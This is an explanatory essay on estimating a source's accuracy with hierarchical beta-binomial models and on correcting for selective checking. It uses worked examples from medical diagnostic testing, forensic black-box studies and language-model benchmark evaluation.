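Suppose another source makes claims in several dozen subject domains, and checkers have sampled most of those domains. Someone might judge the claims exchangeable within each domain, and also judge the domains themselves exchangeable, so that before any results come in, swapping the labels "tax law" and "soil chemistry" would not change any probability. De Finetti's theorem then applies to the domains as well as to the claims within them, and the person must reason as if each domain's accuracy were an independent draw from one common distribution.

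The result is a hierarchical model, in which each domain has its own accuracy and those accuracies come from a common distribution. For claims that are either right or wrong, the usual version is

p_d ~ Beta(α, β)

R_d ~ Binomial(n_d, p_d).

In the first line, the source's accuracy in domain d, p_d, comes from a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. In the second line, the number of correct claims, R_d, among the n_d checked claims is modeled as the number of heads in n_d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p_d.

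Bayes' rule turns these assumptions into a simple estimate. If m = α/(α + β) is the mean of the common distribution and κ = α + β, then the estimated accuracy of a domain is

(R_d + κm) / (n_d + κ).

This is the success rate after adding κ imaginary checked claims, a share m of them right, to the domain's record. *DIAG* (2026) uses the same formula to score mathematics topics from small counts and calls κ the "prior sample size".

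Suppose the common distribution is Beta(16, 4), which has a mean of 80% and κ = 20. This gives the following results for three of the source's domains.

| Right out of checked | Domain's own rate | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 25/30 = 83% | 68–94% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 61/70 = 87% | 78–94% |
| None checked | – | 16/20 = 80% | 60–94% |

The source has the same success rate in two of these domains, but 45 right out of 50 is much better evidence of above-average accuracy than nine out of ten. A source whose true accuracy in a domain is 80% will get at least nine out of ten right 38% of the time, but at least 45 out of 50 only 5% of the time.

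The estimate is a weighted average of the domain's own rate and the common mean, with weight w = n_d/(n_d + κ) on the domain's own rate. With κ = 20, this weight is a third for ten checked claims and five sevenths for fifty. If κ is very large, w is close to zero and every domain gets nearly the same rate. If κ is zero, every domain keeps its own rate, and a domain without checked claims gets no estimate. *PEBS* (2026), which applies partial pooling to human annotators, writes the weight as τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between groups and V is the variance that chance adds to one group's own estimate. For the beta model, the two expressions are equal. A domain's own record therefore counts for more when it is long or when domains really differ a lot.

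### Where the weight of 20 comes from

The weight κ depends on how much the domains differ. The variance of a beta distribution is τ² = m(1 − m)/(κ + 1), which rearranges to

κ = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1.

If the mean is 80%, a weight of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points between domains. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the weight would be 99 and the estimate for the domain with nine right out of ten would be 81%. If it were 15 points, the weight would be about 6 and the estimate 86%.

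So the judge has to estimate the spread of the true accuracies. The observed success rates are more spread out than that because they include luck. With ten checked claims in each domain, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, while the true accuracies have one of 8.7. Luck contributes about 12. Variances add, so the judge subtracts 12² from 15² and takes the square root, which gives about 9, or 8.7 without the rounding.

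Maximum likelihood copes better with domains whose records differ in length. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, write out the likelihood for this model. For each candidate pair α and β, they multiply together, over all the domains, the factors

C(n_d, R_d) × B(R_d + α, n_d − R_d + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, R) is the number of ways to choose R claims out of n and B is the beta function. Each factor is the probability of that domain's count, averaged over its unknown accuracy. The best-fitting pair is the one with the largest product. A full Bayesian analysis gives α and β a prior too and averages over the plausible values, which widens the ranges.

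One can also test whether pooling helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analysed novices' successes and failures on five tasks, where some novices had help from AI and others had only the internet. It compared models that treated the tasks separately with models that partially pooled them, and chose one that pooled. The comparison used leave-one-out cross-validation, which approximates how well a model would predict each result from all the others. Such a test measures how well a model predicts more results like those already in the record, so it can't show that a domain outside the record belongs with the rest.

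The weight is very hard to estimate from few domains. The record of the source with 1,000 claims has only four cells (medical or other, routine or specialist). If we treat the cells as exchangeable and choose the best mean for each weight, the counts are only about 1.2 times as probable with a weight of 20 as with a weight of 100. But the estimate for specialist medical claims, where the source got 15 out of 20 right, is 82% with a weight of 20 and 88% with a weight of 100. Both estimates seem too high for the drug claim because they are pulled towards an average that includes routine claims. If we expect specialist claims to be harder, we should not treat the four cells as exchangeable.

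### A domain that nobody has checked

A hierarchical model can estimate a source's accuracy in a domain where the source has no record. In the example, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% range of 60% to 94%. Checking thousands more claims in the other domains would settle the values of α and β but barely narrow this range, because the range mostly reflects real differences between domains.

The estimate assumes that the unchecked domain is exchangeable with the checked ones. That would be reasonable if checkers chose domains at random, but they usually choose domains where answers are cheap or quick to get, and they may leave a domain alone because its claims are hard to settle. This selection among domains can make the record misleading, just as selection among claims within a domain can. Someone like Ben could treat the checked domains as exchangeable with each other and still see no connection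 between them and the unchecked one. Thirty well-checked domains could not refute that view, just as the 200 checked claims could not refute Ben.

A less drastic approach is to include whatever seems to distinguish the domains as a predictor in the model. Suppose the checkers keep a note of how long a typical claim takes to settle. In half of the checked domains it takes a specialist an hour, and the source's average accuracy there is 85%. In the other half it takes ten hours, and the average is 75%. The overall mean is still 80% and the overall standard deviation still 8.7 points, but cost now explains part of the spread. What remains corresponds to a weight of about 30. A straight-line model of the mean is then

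m_d = 85% − 10 points × log₁₀(hours).

A claim in the unchecked domain would take 100 hours to settle, so the mean estimate of the source's accuracy there is 65%. This is 15 points lower than before, although no result has changed. The distribution is Beta(19.5, 10.5), with a 95% range of about 47% to 81%.

The new estimate also has a weakness, because checking a claim takes no more than ten hours in any of the checked domains. Statisticians often fit such lines to the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. A line through the same two averages on that scale gives 61% for the unchecked domain. The record can't show which line is better, or whether accuracy keeps falling beyond ten hours.

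The source's records from other domains where claims are slow to check would help most. If each claim took 100 hours to check, checking ten random claims from each of four such domains would take 4,000 hours, which explains why nobody has done it. It would take less time to check what the source said in a domain that was slow to check then but is quicker now, perhaps because of a new instrument or a newly opened archive. The records of similar sources in the unchecked domain would also be useful, if anyone has checked them. In each case the checkers need a fair sample of the domain's claims, because the few that are quick to check in a slow domain may be unusually easy to get right.

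Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested this kind of estimate on language models, treating question topics as domains. They predicted a model's accuracy on each topic by regression, using features such as the topic's description and the model's stated confidence, and combined the prediction with the model's success rate on a small sample of the topic's questions. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the model's accuracy on all the available questions. On average, the mean squared error of the combined estimates was 30% lower than that of the sample success rates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone.

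For a domain with no checked claims, however, the combined estimate is just the regression. In one set of text-generation tasks, the regression alone was typically off by about 14 points, compared with 3 for the separate success rates and 4 for the combination. The combination did well there because it could use results from each topic, which an unchecked domain doesn't have.

Adding a predictor for whether a claim is routine or specialist also gives a better estimate for the drug claim. The model then pulls the estimate from 75% (15 of 20 specialist medical claims correct) towards the specialist rate of 80%. If that rate has a weight of 20 claims, the estimate is (15 + 16)/(20 + 20), or about 78%. This uses both the 20 closest claims and the other specialist ones, although the weight is still an assumption.

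### Exchangeable does not mean alike

Treating domains as exchangeable in a hierarchical model means only that, with the information in use, nobody can say beforehand which domains are the better ones. The domains can still differ by any amount. If the differences turn out to be large, the estimated spread will be large too, and each domain will mostly keep its own rate. Critics have nonetheless long suspected that hierarchical models assume that everything in them is similar. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when records show that they differ widely.

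This also explains a result that once seemed paradoxical. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinking estimates of three or more quantities towards a common point can reduce their total expected squared error, even if the quantities are unrelated. The gain is tiny if the quantities are far apart, because the estimates then hardly move. If they happen to lie close together, that is useful information even when they are unrelated.

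Kempthorne's objection is stronger when a person knows something about *which* schools are better. *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?* (Saunders, 2026) gives the example of an election expert who forecasts the share of House seats that Democrats will win in each American state. An expert who expects a higher share in Washington than in California cannot treat the states as exchangeable, though one who makes the same forecast for every state may be able to. As Saunders notes, exchangeability is easier to justify the less a person knows. An expert who does know something can put that knowledge into the model, through fixed differences between states or predictors such as the last election's results, and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable. The cost of checking served as such a predictor for the unchecked domain.

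Saunders thinks a hierarchical model is rarely the wrong choice, and that the exceptions are cases where order matters, as with places on a map or points in time. If a source improves every month, its June record will be more like its May record than its record from a year earlier. Treating the months as exchangeable would pull the June estimate towards an average that includes the source's worst months. A model that assumes neighbouring months are most alike would be better.

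The average can also mislead when a source's accuracy clusters around two levels. Suppose a source is about 95% accurate in half of its domains, where it copies from good databases, and about 65% accurate in the other half, where it guesses. The average of 80% is a reasonable estimate for a claim from a randomly chosen domain, but it is off by about 15 points in each domain. Finding out whether the source had a database for the unchecked domain would help more than refining the weight given to its record in other domains.

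### Hierarchical models of AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks are sets of test questions with known answers, often grouped by subject, so they supply long records in many domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for fitting hierarchical models to benchmark results. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built it partly because running an advanced model on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, and evaluators may have fewer than 20 results to work with.

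In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, was right on an estimated 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions. A hierarchical statistical model instead estimates overall accuracy at about 65%, halfway between the two domains, with a range wide enough to include both.

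Two domains are very few for estimating how much accuracy varies between domains, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which domains would typically lie within roughly a tenth of a log-odds unit of their common mean, or two to three percentage points for accuracies near 50%. Coding and reasoning were about 1.8 units apart. With thousands of questions in each domain, the prior hardly affects the accuracy estimates for these two, but it would strongly affect any prediction for a third domain with no results.

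Researchers also disagree about how widely to pool records. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, pool related subdomains, such as coding in Python and coding in C++, but treat broad domains such as law and coding as independent. They also use a set of priors instead of one and report the resulting range of answers, a sensible precaution when the record is short.

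*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for pooling records more widely. It examined the scores of 4,272 language models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The correlations between models' scores in each pair of subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92, so a model that beats its rivals in one subject usually beats them in another. This seems to count against treating law and coding as independent. But the models ranged from very small to very large, and about 98% were community variants, mostly of a few closely related base models. Scores would probably be less correlated among models of similar overall strength.

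A model can be more accurate in some subjects than in others even when scores across subjects are highly correlated. Most models did well in marketing and badly in abstract algebra. A model's strong marketing score helps to predict its algebra score only if one also knows how well other models do in algebra.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy really differs between subjects or only appears to by luck. They ran six small open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, which cover 57 subjects in four broad domains. They split each subject's questions at random into two halves, measured each model's accuracy on both halves, and correlated the two sets of accuracies across the subjects in each domain. Over 500 random splits, the average correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, depending on the model and the domain. If luck had caused the differences, the correlations would have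 been near zero. A single accuracy for all subjects therefore describes these models poorly.

This makes the overall score much less certain. Treating all 14,042 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.8 points. The hierarchical model gives 3.3 to 5.3 points, because it treats the 57 subjects as a sample of the subjects the test could have covered. The wider margin is the appropriate one for a claim about a model's general knowledge. To estimate a model's score on all of MMLU, a random 5,000 questions are enough to come within 1.54 points with 95% confidence, without estimating the spread between subjects.

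The published figures also give a rough idea of realistic weights. The subject accuracies of the six models have standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, which correspond to weights of about 7 to 25 by the formula for κ. Allowing for luck would raise these weights somewhat. A weight of 20 is plausible for sources like these, but a weight of 100 would mean far more uniform accuracy than any of the six models showed.

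Lin and colleagues pooled subjects within the four broad domains but did not estimate a common distribution for the domains themselves, because four are too few. They also warn that their intervals leave out the uncertainty in the fitted α and β, and that the split-half test checks a consequence of the hierarchical model without proving exchangeability. MMLU includes only subjects for which someone could write questions with known answers, so even a perfect split-half correlation would be no evidence about subjects for which nobody can write such questions.

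## Finding out how claims came to be checked, and correcting for it

Every estimate for the drug claim so far is based on the assumption that the checked specialist claims are typical of specialist claims in general. Whether they are depends on the checking mechanism, the process that determines which claims get checked. It might be a written rule, a budget, or the habits of whoever had time to check.

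Statisticians can treat this as a missing-data problem, which they have studied for decades in surveys where people skip questions and trials where patients drop out. The truth values of the 800 unchecked claims exist but are missing from the table, and it matters whether the reason they are missing is related to whether the claims are true.

### Three checking mechanisms

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that makes data go missing. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers had usually assumed that data went missing totally at random, and Rubin recommended that they model the process explicitly instead. The classification that grew out of his paper has three mechanisms. Let Y be 1 if a claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, let R be 1 if someone checked it, and let X stand for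 everything recorded about all the claims, checked or not, such as their subject.

Truth values are *missing completely at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1), meaning that every claim has the same chance of being checked. The 92% success rate then carries over to the unchecked claims, apart from chance variation.

The outcomes of unchecked claims are *missing at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). This means that the chance of a claim being checked (R = 1) may depend on its recorded features X but, given those, not on whether it is correct (Y). For example, an office might check 40% of routine claims and one in 15 specialist claims, choosing at random within each kind. The success rate among checked claims is then sound for each kind, but the overall rate of 92% is not sound for all claims together, because routine claims are overrepresented among those checked.

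They are *missing not at random* if the chance of being checked still depends on Y after allowing for X. This happens when a reader checks whatever looks wrong and is somewhat good at spotting errors. Then neither the overall rate nor the rate for each kind of claim is reliable.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because a rule that favours checking routine claims is not random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that statisticians have also used the term for two different conditions. One concerns only the gaps in the data that actually occurred, and the other concerns every pattern of gaps that could have occurred.

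Which mechanism applies depends partly on what people have recorded about the claims. Suppose the suspicious reader checks every claim that contains a suspiciously round number. If nobody records which claims contain such numbers, the truth values are missing not at random. Once somebody records this, the judge can correct for the reader's habit, because it depends on a recorded feature.

### Selection that makes a source look worse

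In the running example, the checked claims probably make the source look more accurate than it is. Selection can easily make a source look less accurate instead, and it usually does for politicians and newspapers, because professional fact-checkers look for falsehoods.

*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a method that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. They ask whether a claim, if believed, would leave people with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and motive to act on it. Cunliffe-Jones developed these questions from 250 claims that fact-checkers had already found inaccurate or misleading. The method is a sensible way to spend scarce time, but it produces a badly biased sample of a source's claims. Suppose a politician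 makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true. If fact-checkers check 40 of the 50 false ones and 19 of the true ones, the politician's record is 19 right out of 59, or 32%. An equally accurate rival whose false claims seem harmless will have a much better record.

Ordinary readers also pick doubtful claims. Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, asked people to submit statements they were personally unsure about to an AI fact-checking system, and analysed 2,473 statements from 457 participants. A language model scored each one against evidence from the web, from 0 for unsupported or false to 1 for well supported or true. The average was 0.58. This does not mean that people's usual sources are right about 58% of the time, because these are only the statements that somebody doubted. Another 21.4% or so of a typical reader's requests will never enter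 any record. That was the share the researchers' model classed as impossible to settle with evidence, such as moral judgements and speculative predictions. (No human checked the model's sorting, so the share is approximate.)

A low success rate among checked claims is no better evidence about the unchecked ones than a high rate. In both cases the judge needs to know how the claims were picked for checking.

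### Reweighting the record

If the checkers chose which claims to check by topic, the judge can correct for this by applying the source's success rate on checked claims in each topic to the unchecked claims in that topic.

| | Checked and right | Success rate | Unchecked | Expected right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 152 of 160 | 95% | 240 | 228 |
| Specialist | 32 of 40 | 80% | 560 | 448 |
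| Total | 184 of 200 | 92% | 800 | 676 |

An estimated 676 of the 800 unchecked claims are right, or 84.5%, which is 60 fewer than the 736 that a rate of 92% would give.

Inverse probability weighting gives the same figure. Checkers settled 160 of the 400 routine claims, a chance of 0.4, and 40 of the 600 specialist claims, a chance of one in 15. Each checked claim gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being checked, so a checked routine claim stands for 2.5 claims and a checked specialist claim stands for 15. The weighted number of right claims is 152 × 2.5 + 32 × 15 = 860 out of 1,000. Subtracting the 184 already known to be right leaves an estimated 676 among the unchecked claims. This method has no advantage over the table when there are only two kinds of claim, but it becomes useful when claims differ in many recorded ways, because a single statistical model can estimate each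 claim's chance of being checked from all those features.

Reweighting has weak points even when the truth values are missing at random. If nobody has ever checked a claim about children's doses, there is no checked claim to weight, and the judge has to use evidence from other domains or admit ignorance. The estimate is also unstable when some claims had a very small chance of being checked, because the few that were checked get large weights. If one more of the 40 checked specialist claims had been wrong, the plain success rate would have fallen by half a point, but the reweighted estimate would have fallen by 1.75 points. By a standard formula, the 200 weighted claims give about as much information as 100 claims drawn at random. The 95% range around the reweighted 84.5% is roughly 74% to 91%, compared with 87% to 95% around the misleading 92%.

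Without a written rule for which claims get checked, the judge has to estimate each claim's chance of being checked, and a bad model of those chances gives bad weights. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, recommends "doubly robust" estimates for medical tests, which combine a model of who gets checked with a model of what the check will find. These estimates are close to correct in large samples if either model is correct. But both models use only recorded features, so neither helps if checking depends on the truth in a way those features miss.

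### One record, two histories

That could easily happen here, since a good reference work helps both the checker settle a specialist question and the source get it right. If the source was right on only 60% of the 560 specialist claims that nobody checked, then 228 + 336 = 564 of the 800 are right, or 70.5%.

| History of the specialist claims | Chance of a check if right | Chance of a check if wrong | Unchecked and right | Accuracy on all 800 |
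|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking had nothing to do with truth | 6.7% | 6.7% | 448 of 560 | 84.5% |
| Right claims were easier to check | 8.7% | 3.4% | 336 of 560 | 70.5% |

Either history would produce the same 40 checked specialist claims, 32 right and 8 wrong, so we can't tell from the checked record which one happened.

This is a general result. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any model in which data go missing for reasons tied to their values, there is another in which they go missing at random and which fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they imply about the missing data. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) explains that any statistic computed from the observed data therefore has the same distribution under both. No test on the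 observed data can tell the models apart, just as a longer record could not have settled the disagreement between Ann and Ben.

The judge needs the ratio between the two chances in the table, which is about 2.5 in the second history. Alonzo describes a method that Zhou published in 1993 for medical tests, which gives a correct estimate if this ratio is known. In the example, a ratio of 2 gives an accuracy of 74.5% on the unchecked claims. If wrong specialist claims were twice as likely to be checked as right ones, the accuracy would be about 91%, close to the original naive estimate. Alonzo says the ratio is not usually known and may be hard to estimate. A judge with no idea of the ratio can only state a range or have a random sample of claims audited.

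### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers ran into this problem when measuring the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Each test result is a claim about one patient, and the check is usually a biopsy or another procedure too invasive or costly to do on everyone, so doctors mostly order it for patients who tested positive. Begg and Greenes described the resulting error, verification bias, in 1983 and showed how to correct it.

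In Alonzo's worked example, 100 of 1,000 people have the disease. The test flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80%, and clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, so its specificity is 90%. Doctors then verify all 170 positives but only 83 of the 830 negatives. Among the people they verified, the test flagged 80 of 82 ill people and cleared 81 of 171 healthy ones. This uneven checking makes the test's sensitivity look like 98% instead of 80%, its specificity 47% instead of 90%, and its overall accuracy 64% instead of 89%.

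Begg and Greenes's correction works here because the doctors' decision to verify a patient depended only on the test's verdict. The share of correct verdicts is therefore the same among verified patients as among all patients, at 47% for positives and 98% for negatives. Applying each rate to all the patients with that verdict recovers the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. This is the calculation that gave 84.5%, with the test's verdict in place of the claim's topic. It fails if doctors also consider other things they know about the patient when deciding whom to verify, because even the rates for positives and negatives are then biased, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains.

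Correcting for selective checking can greatly change accuracy estimates. Alonzo describes a study of 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, a heart scan that looks for narrowed arteries. Doctors checked the result with a more invasive examination in 62.5% of the people who tested positive but only 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the people checked, the scan's sensitivity was 74.1% and its specificity was 65.0%. After the Begg and Greenes correction, sensitivity fell to 24.0% and specificity rose to 94.4%.

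The scan probably misses fewer than three-quarters of cases. The corrected sensitivity of 24.0% depends on 28 people who tested negative and had the examination anyway, 15 of whom had the disease. The correction assumes that the other 379 people who tested negative were just as likely to have it. But doctors presumably sent those 28 for an invasive procedure because something else about them was worrying, in which case 24.0% is too low. Alonzo shows that the uncorrected pair of figures must be wrong, because no possible pattern of disease among the unexamined patients would produce it.

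Small numbers can also distort the correction. In the example with 1,000 people, only two of the 83 verified negatives were ill. If there had been one by chance, the corrected sensitivity would be 89%, and if there had been three, 73%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found the standard corrections unreliable when there are few such false negatives. Researchers have often not attempted a correction. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias, and another of 112 studies in major journals, in which 54% had verification bias.

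### Comparing corrected estimates with the truth

Since the record can't show whether a correction worked, the most useful evidence comes from the few cases where somebody later checked nearly everything.

A study in Zimbabwe evaluated a cheap screening test for cervical cancer, in which a nurse or doctor applies vinegar to the cervix and looks for changes in colour. In the first phase, the researchers planned to verify the positives and a random 10% of the negatives. The raw figures were a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 34%. Weighting the verified negatives to represent all the negatives changed these to 20% and 80%. A test with those figures is useless because it flags a fifth of ill women and a fifth of healthy ones. In the second phase, the researchers verified nearly all the women and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 64%.

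The weighted estimate of sensitivity was further from the second-phase figure than the raw one because the country had run out of capacity for the confirming examination and negatives were no longer being selected at random. Adjusting for the two other factors on record, Pap smear results and a history of sexually transmitted disease, did not fully correct the problem. The researchers also calculated that, with 9% of women ill, more than half of the negatives would have to be verified for the range for sensitivity to have a better than 90% chance of including the true value.

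A newer example comes from research on language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers want to know how faithful this reasoning is, meaning how far it reflects what actually produced the answer. One test changes a number in the middle of a problem and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some researchers apply such tests only to problems the model originally got right. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) used arithmetic problems where a program could compute the correct answer both before and after the change. This let them score every case and compare the result with the score for the originally correct ones alone.

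GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 problems correctly. It responded properly to the change in 50.7% of all problems but in 58.1% of those it got right, so keeping only correct answers raised its measured faithfulness by 7.4 points (95% range 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models, tested on smaller samples, had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the range included zero for the first two.

Pan and Pan then tried to remove the gap by reweighting, using the number of operations in each problem as a measure of difficulty. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap for GLM-5.3, so most of the selection came from something they had not recorded. This is only one setting, and arithmetic problems are unusually tidy, but the result suggests that splitting claims into routine and specialist may not correct for most of the selection.

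They also give an exact formula for the gap, which works for any kind of selection. For checked claims it is

(success rate on checked claims) − (success rate on all claims) = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1),

where Cov(Y, R) is the covariance between being right and being checked, a measure of how far the two go together. Dividing by the share of claims checked makes the gap large when that share is small. In the second history above, the source is right on 74.8% of all 1,000 claims, 17.2 points below its success rate on checked ones. The correlation between being right and being checked that produces this gap is only about 0.2.

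### Using what is known from outside the record

Missing truth values cause the most trouble when the person who decides whether to check a claim knows something that the person assessing the source does not. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant will commit a crime on release only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether someone will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Judges and lenders see things that are never recorded.

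*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) models this for medical tests. Each patient's risk depends on recorded features and an unrecorded part, such as the patient's visible pain. The chance of being tested rises with risk but also depends on other influences, such as screening policy. Without further information, the untested patients could all be ill or all be healthy, so the researchers add two constraints. The first is the known prevalence of the disease in the whole population. The second, the "expertise constraint", is that some features affect testing only through risk. For instance, a woman's height should not change her chance of a cancer test once her risk is taken into account.

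The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British health database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers fixed the prevalence in the whole group at 2%. Without that constraint, the model's risk estimates rose with age and then fell, which contradicts what is known about the disease. Britain invites women for screening from the age of 50, so those who have a mammogram much earlier tend to be at unusually high risk. With the constraint, the estimates rose steadily with age. Some untested women came back for a later visit, and among them the fifth with the highest estimated risk had cancer 2.5 times as often as the fifth with the lowest (4.1% against 1.6%). This is decent evidence that the model's estimates are informative about untested women, though those who came back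 may not be typical of that group.

One outside total can do the same for the source's 1,000 claims. Suppose a regulator publishes that 250 of them were wrong, without saying which. Checkers have found 16 of these. If 5% of the 240 unchecked routine claims are wrong, that accounts for another 12, which leaves 222 among the 560 unchecked specialist claims. The source is then right on about 60% of those, and the second history was close to the truth. The 200 individual checks could not have shown this. The total has to be trustworthy, though, and it has its own selection problem if the regulator counts only errors that somebody complained about.

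### When the source picks the questions

People whose accuracy is being measured sometimes decide which of their answers go into the record. In forensic "black-box" studies, researchers who know the answers ask examiners whether pairs of fingerprints or bullets match. American courts use the resulting error rates when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. But examiners leave many pairs unanswered, and the published error rates don't account for this.

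Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, measured how much data was missing from a study of palm-print examiners. Of the 328 examiners who enrolled, 185 gave a decision on at least one pair of prints from different people. Those 185 decided 2,560 of the 4,070 such pairs assigned to them, so 37% were missing. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false matches, although they were only 18% of the active participants. They were also more likely to leave most of the test blank, making up 29% of the 49 examiners who skipped over half of their items but 19% of all 197 examiners for whom there was enough information. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, which is weak evidence. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern. Two other traits associated with errors were not associated with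 skipping.

Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study of bullet comparisons modelled on one by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, which had reported 20 false matches in 2,842 decisions, or 0.7%. In the simulation, about 18% of answers were missing, and examiners skipped 87% of the pairs they would have got wrong. The error rate was also 0.7% among the remaining answers, but 3.6% across all pairs. Missing answers could therefore have hidden a higher error rate in the real study, but the simulation does not show that they did. Data released later did not fit the simulation, because every false match came from an examiner who had answered everything.

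Khan and Carriquiry's second paper, *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023), uses hierarchical models to estimate the missing answers. A reported error rate of 0.4% became at least 8.4%, and over 28% if "inconclusive" counted as a missing answer rather than a correct one. Khan and Carriquiry say that their models do not solve the problem, because the studies have not released the information needed for a proper adjustment, so these estimates should not be quoted as the true error rates. But the size of the difference shows how much the error rate depends on how answers such as "inconclusive" are treated. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, also object to counting every such answer as correct.

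The same thing happens outside forensic laboratories. Forecasters who publish only confident predictions, and AI systems that decline questions they find hard, have records only on the questions they chose to answer. Those records are good evidence of their accuracy on similar questions, but poor evidence of their accuracy on questions they would answer only if pressed.

### Writing down who checked what, and why

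The record can't show how claims came to be checked, so someone has to describe that from other evidence, preferably while the checking is going on. Khan and Carriquiry say the data they would need for the forensic studies include every item assigned to each examiner, the examiner's response or lack of one, and a way to link the answers to the examiners' backgrounds.

A similar log for the source's 1,000 claims should record, for each claim, whether anyone considered checking it, who made the choice, what they knew about the claim at the time, and whether they tried to settle it and gave up. The abandoned checks are especially useful. If checkers started on 70 specialist claims and settled 40, the other 30 are a sample of claims that are hard to settle. Spending ten times the usual effort on a few of them would directly test whether the source is less accurate on such claims. Checkers can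 run this test only if the log includes the 30 abandoned checks.

The log should also describe what the checkers did, not what they were supposed to do. The first phase of the Zimbabwe study was designed with a good random sample, but the design was not followed in practice.

### Telling checked claims from unchecked ones by their text

If the checked claims are a fair sample, reading a claim should not help anyone guess whether it has been checked. This idea comes from work on contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's questions during training. To detect it, researchers can compare the test's questions with others that the model can't have seen. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires that, apart from any contamination, someone given only the text of a question do no better than chance at saying which set it came from. The only exact way to meet this condition is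 to assign the questions to the two sets at random. A common shortcut, using questions written after the model's training ended, fails because newer questions differ in topic and vocabulary. Other researchers have shown that a classifier can then tell the two sets apart without consulting the model.

Checked claims are often older than unchecked ones, because people have had more time to check them. To test for differences between the two groups, one trains a classifier to predict from a claim's text whether it has been checked, and scores it on claims it did not see in training. The score should be the average of its success rates on the two groups, so that random guessing gives 50%. In the example, guessing that routine claims are checked and specialist ones are not is right for 80% of the checked claims and 70% of the unchecked ones, a score of 75%, so the 200 claims fail the test even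 without a trained classifier. The next step is to repeat the test separately on routine and specialist claims.

The usual way to test whether a score is better than chance is to shuffle the "checked" labels many times and see how often the shuffled data give as high a score. The classifier has to be retrained for each shuffle. In Braun's simulations, a shortcut that kept the trained classifier fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with about 2% with retraining. One of Braun's p-values also rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when the test allowed for the uncertainty in an estimated baseline.

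A classifier's ability to tell checked claims from unchecked ones doesn't prove that the record is misleading. The classifier may have learned that checkers prefer short claims, and length may have no bearing on whether a claim is right. But the features that distinguish checked claims are the obvious ones to reweight by, and the classifier's estimated probability that each claim was checked can be used to calculate the weights.

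Passing the test proves much less than it seems to. A claim's text does not include everything that affects whether it gets checked, such as whether a colleague owned the right reference book. If the source is an AI system, the text will not show whether the claim appeared in its training data, which may make the claim easier both to get right and to check. The test is also weak when few claims were checked. With only 40 checked specialist claims, luck alone can move the score by about eight points in either direction.

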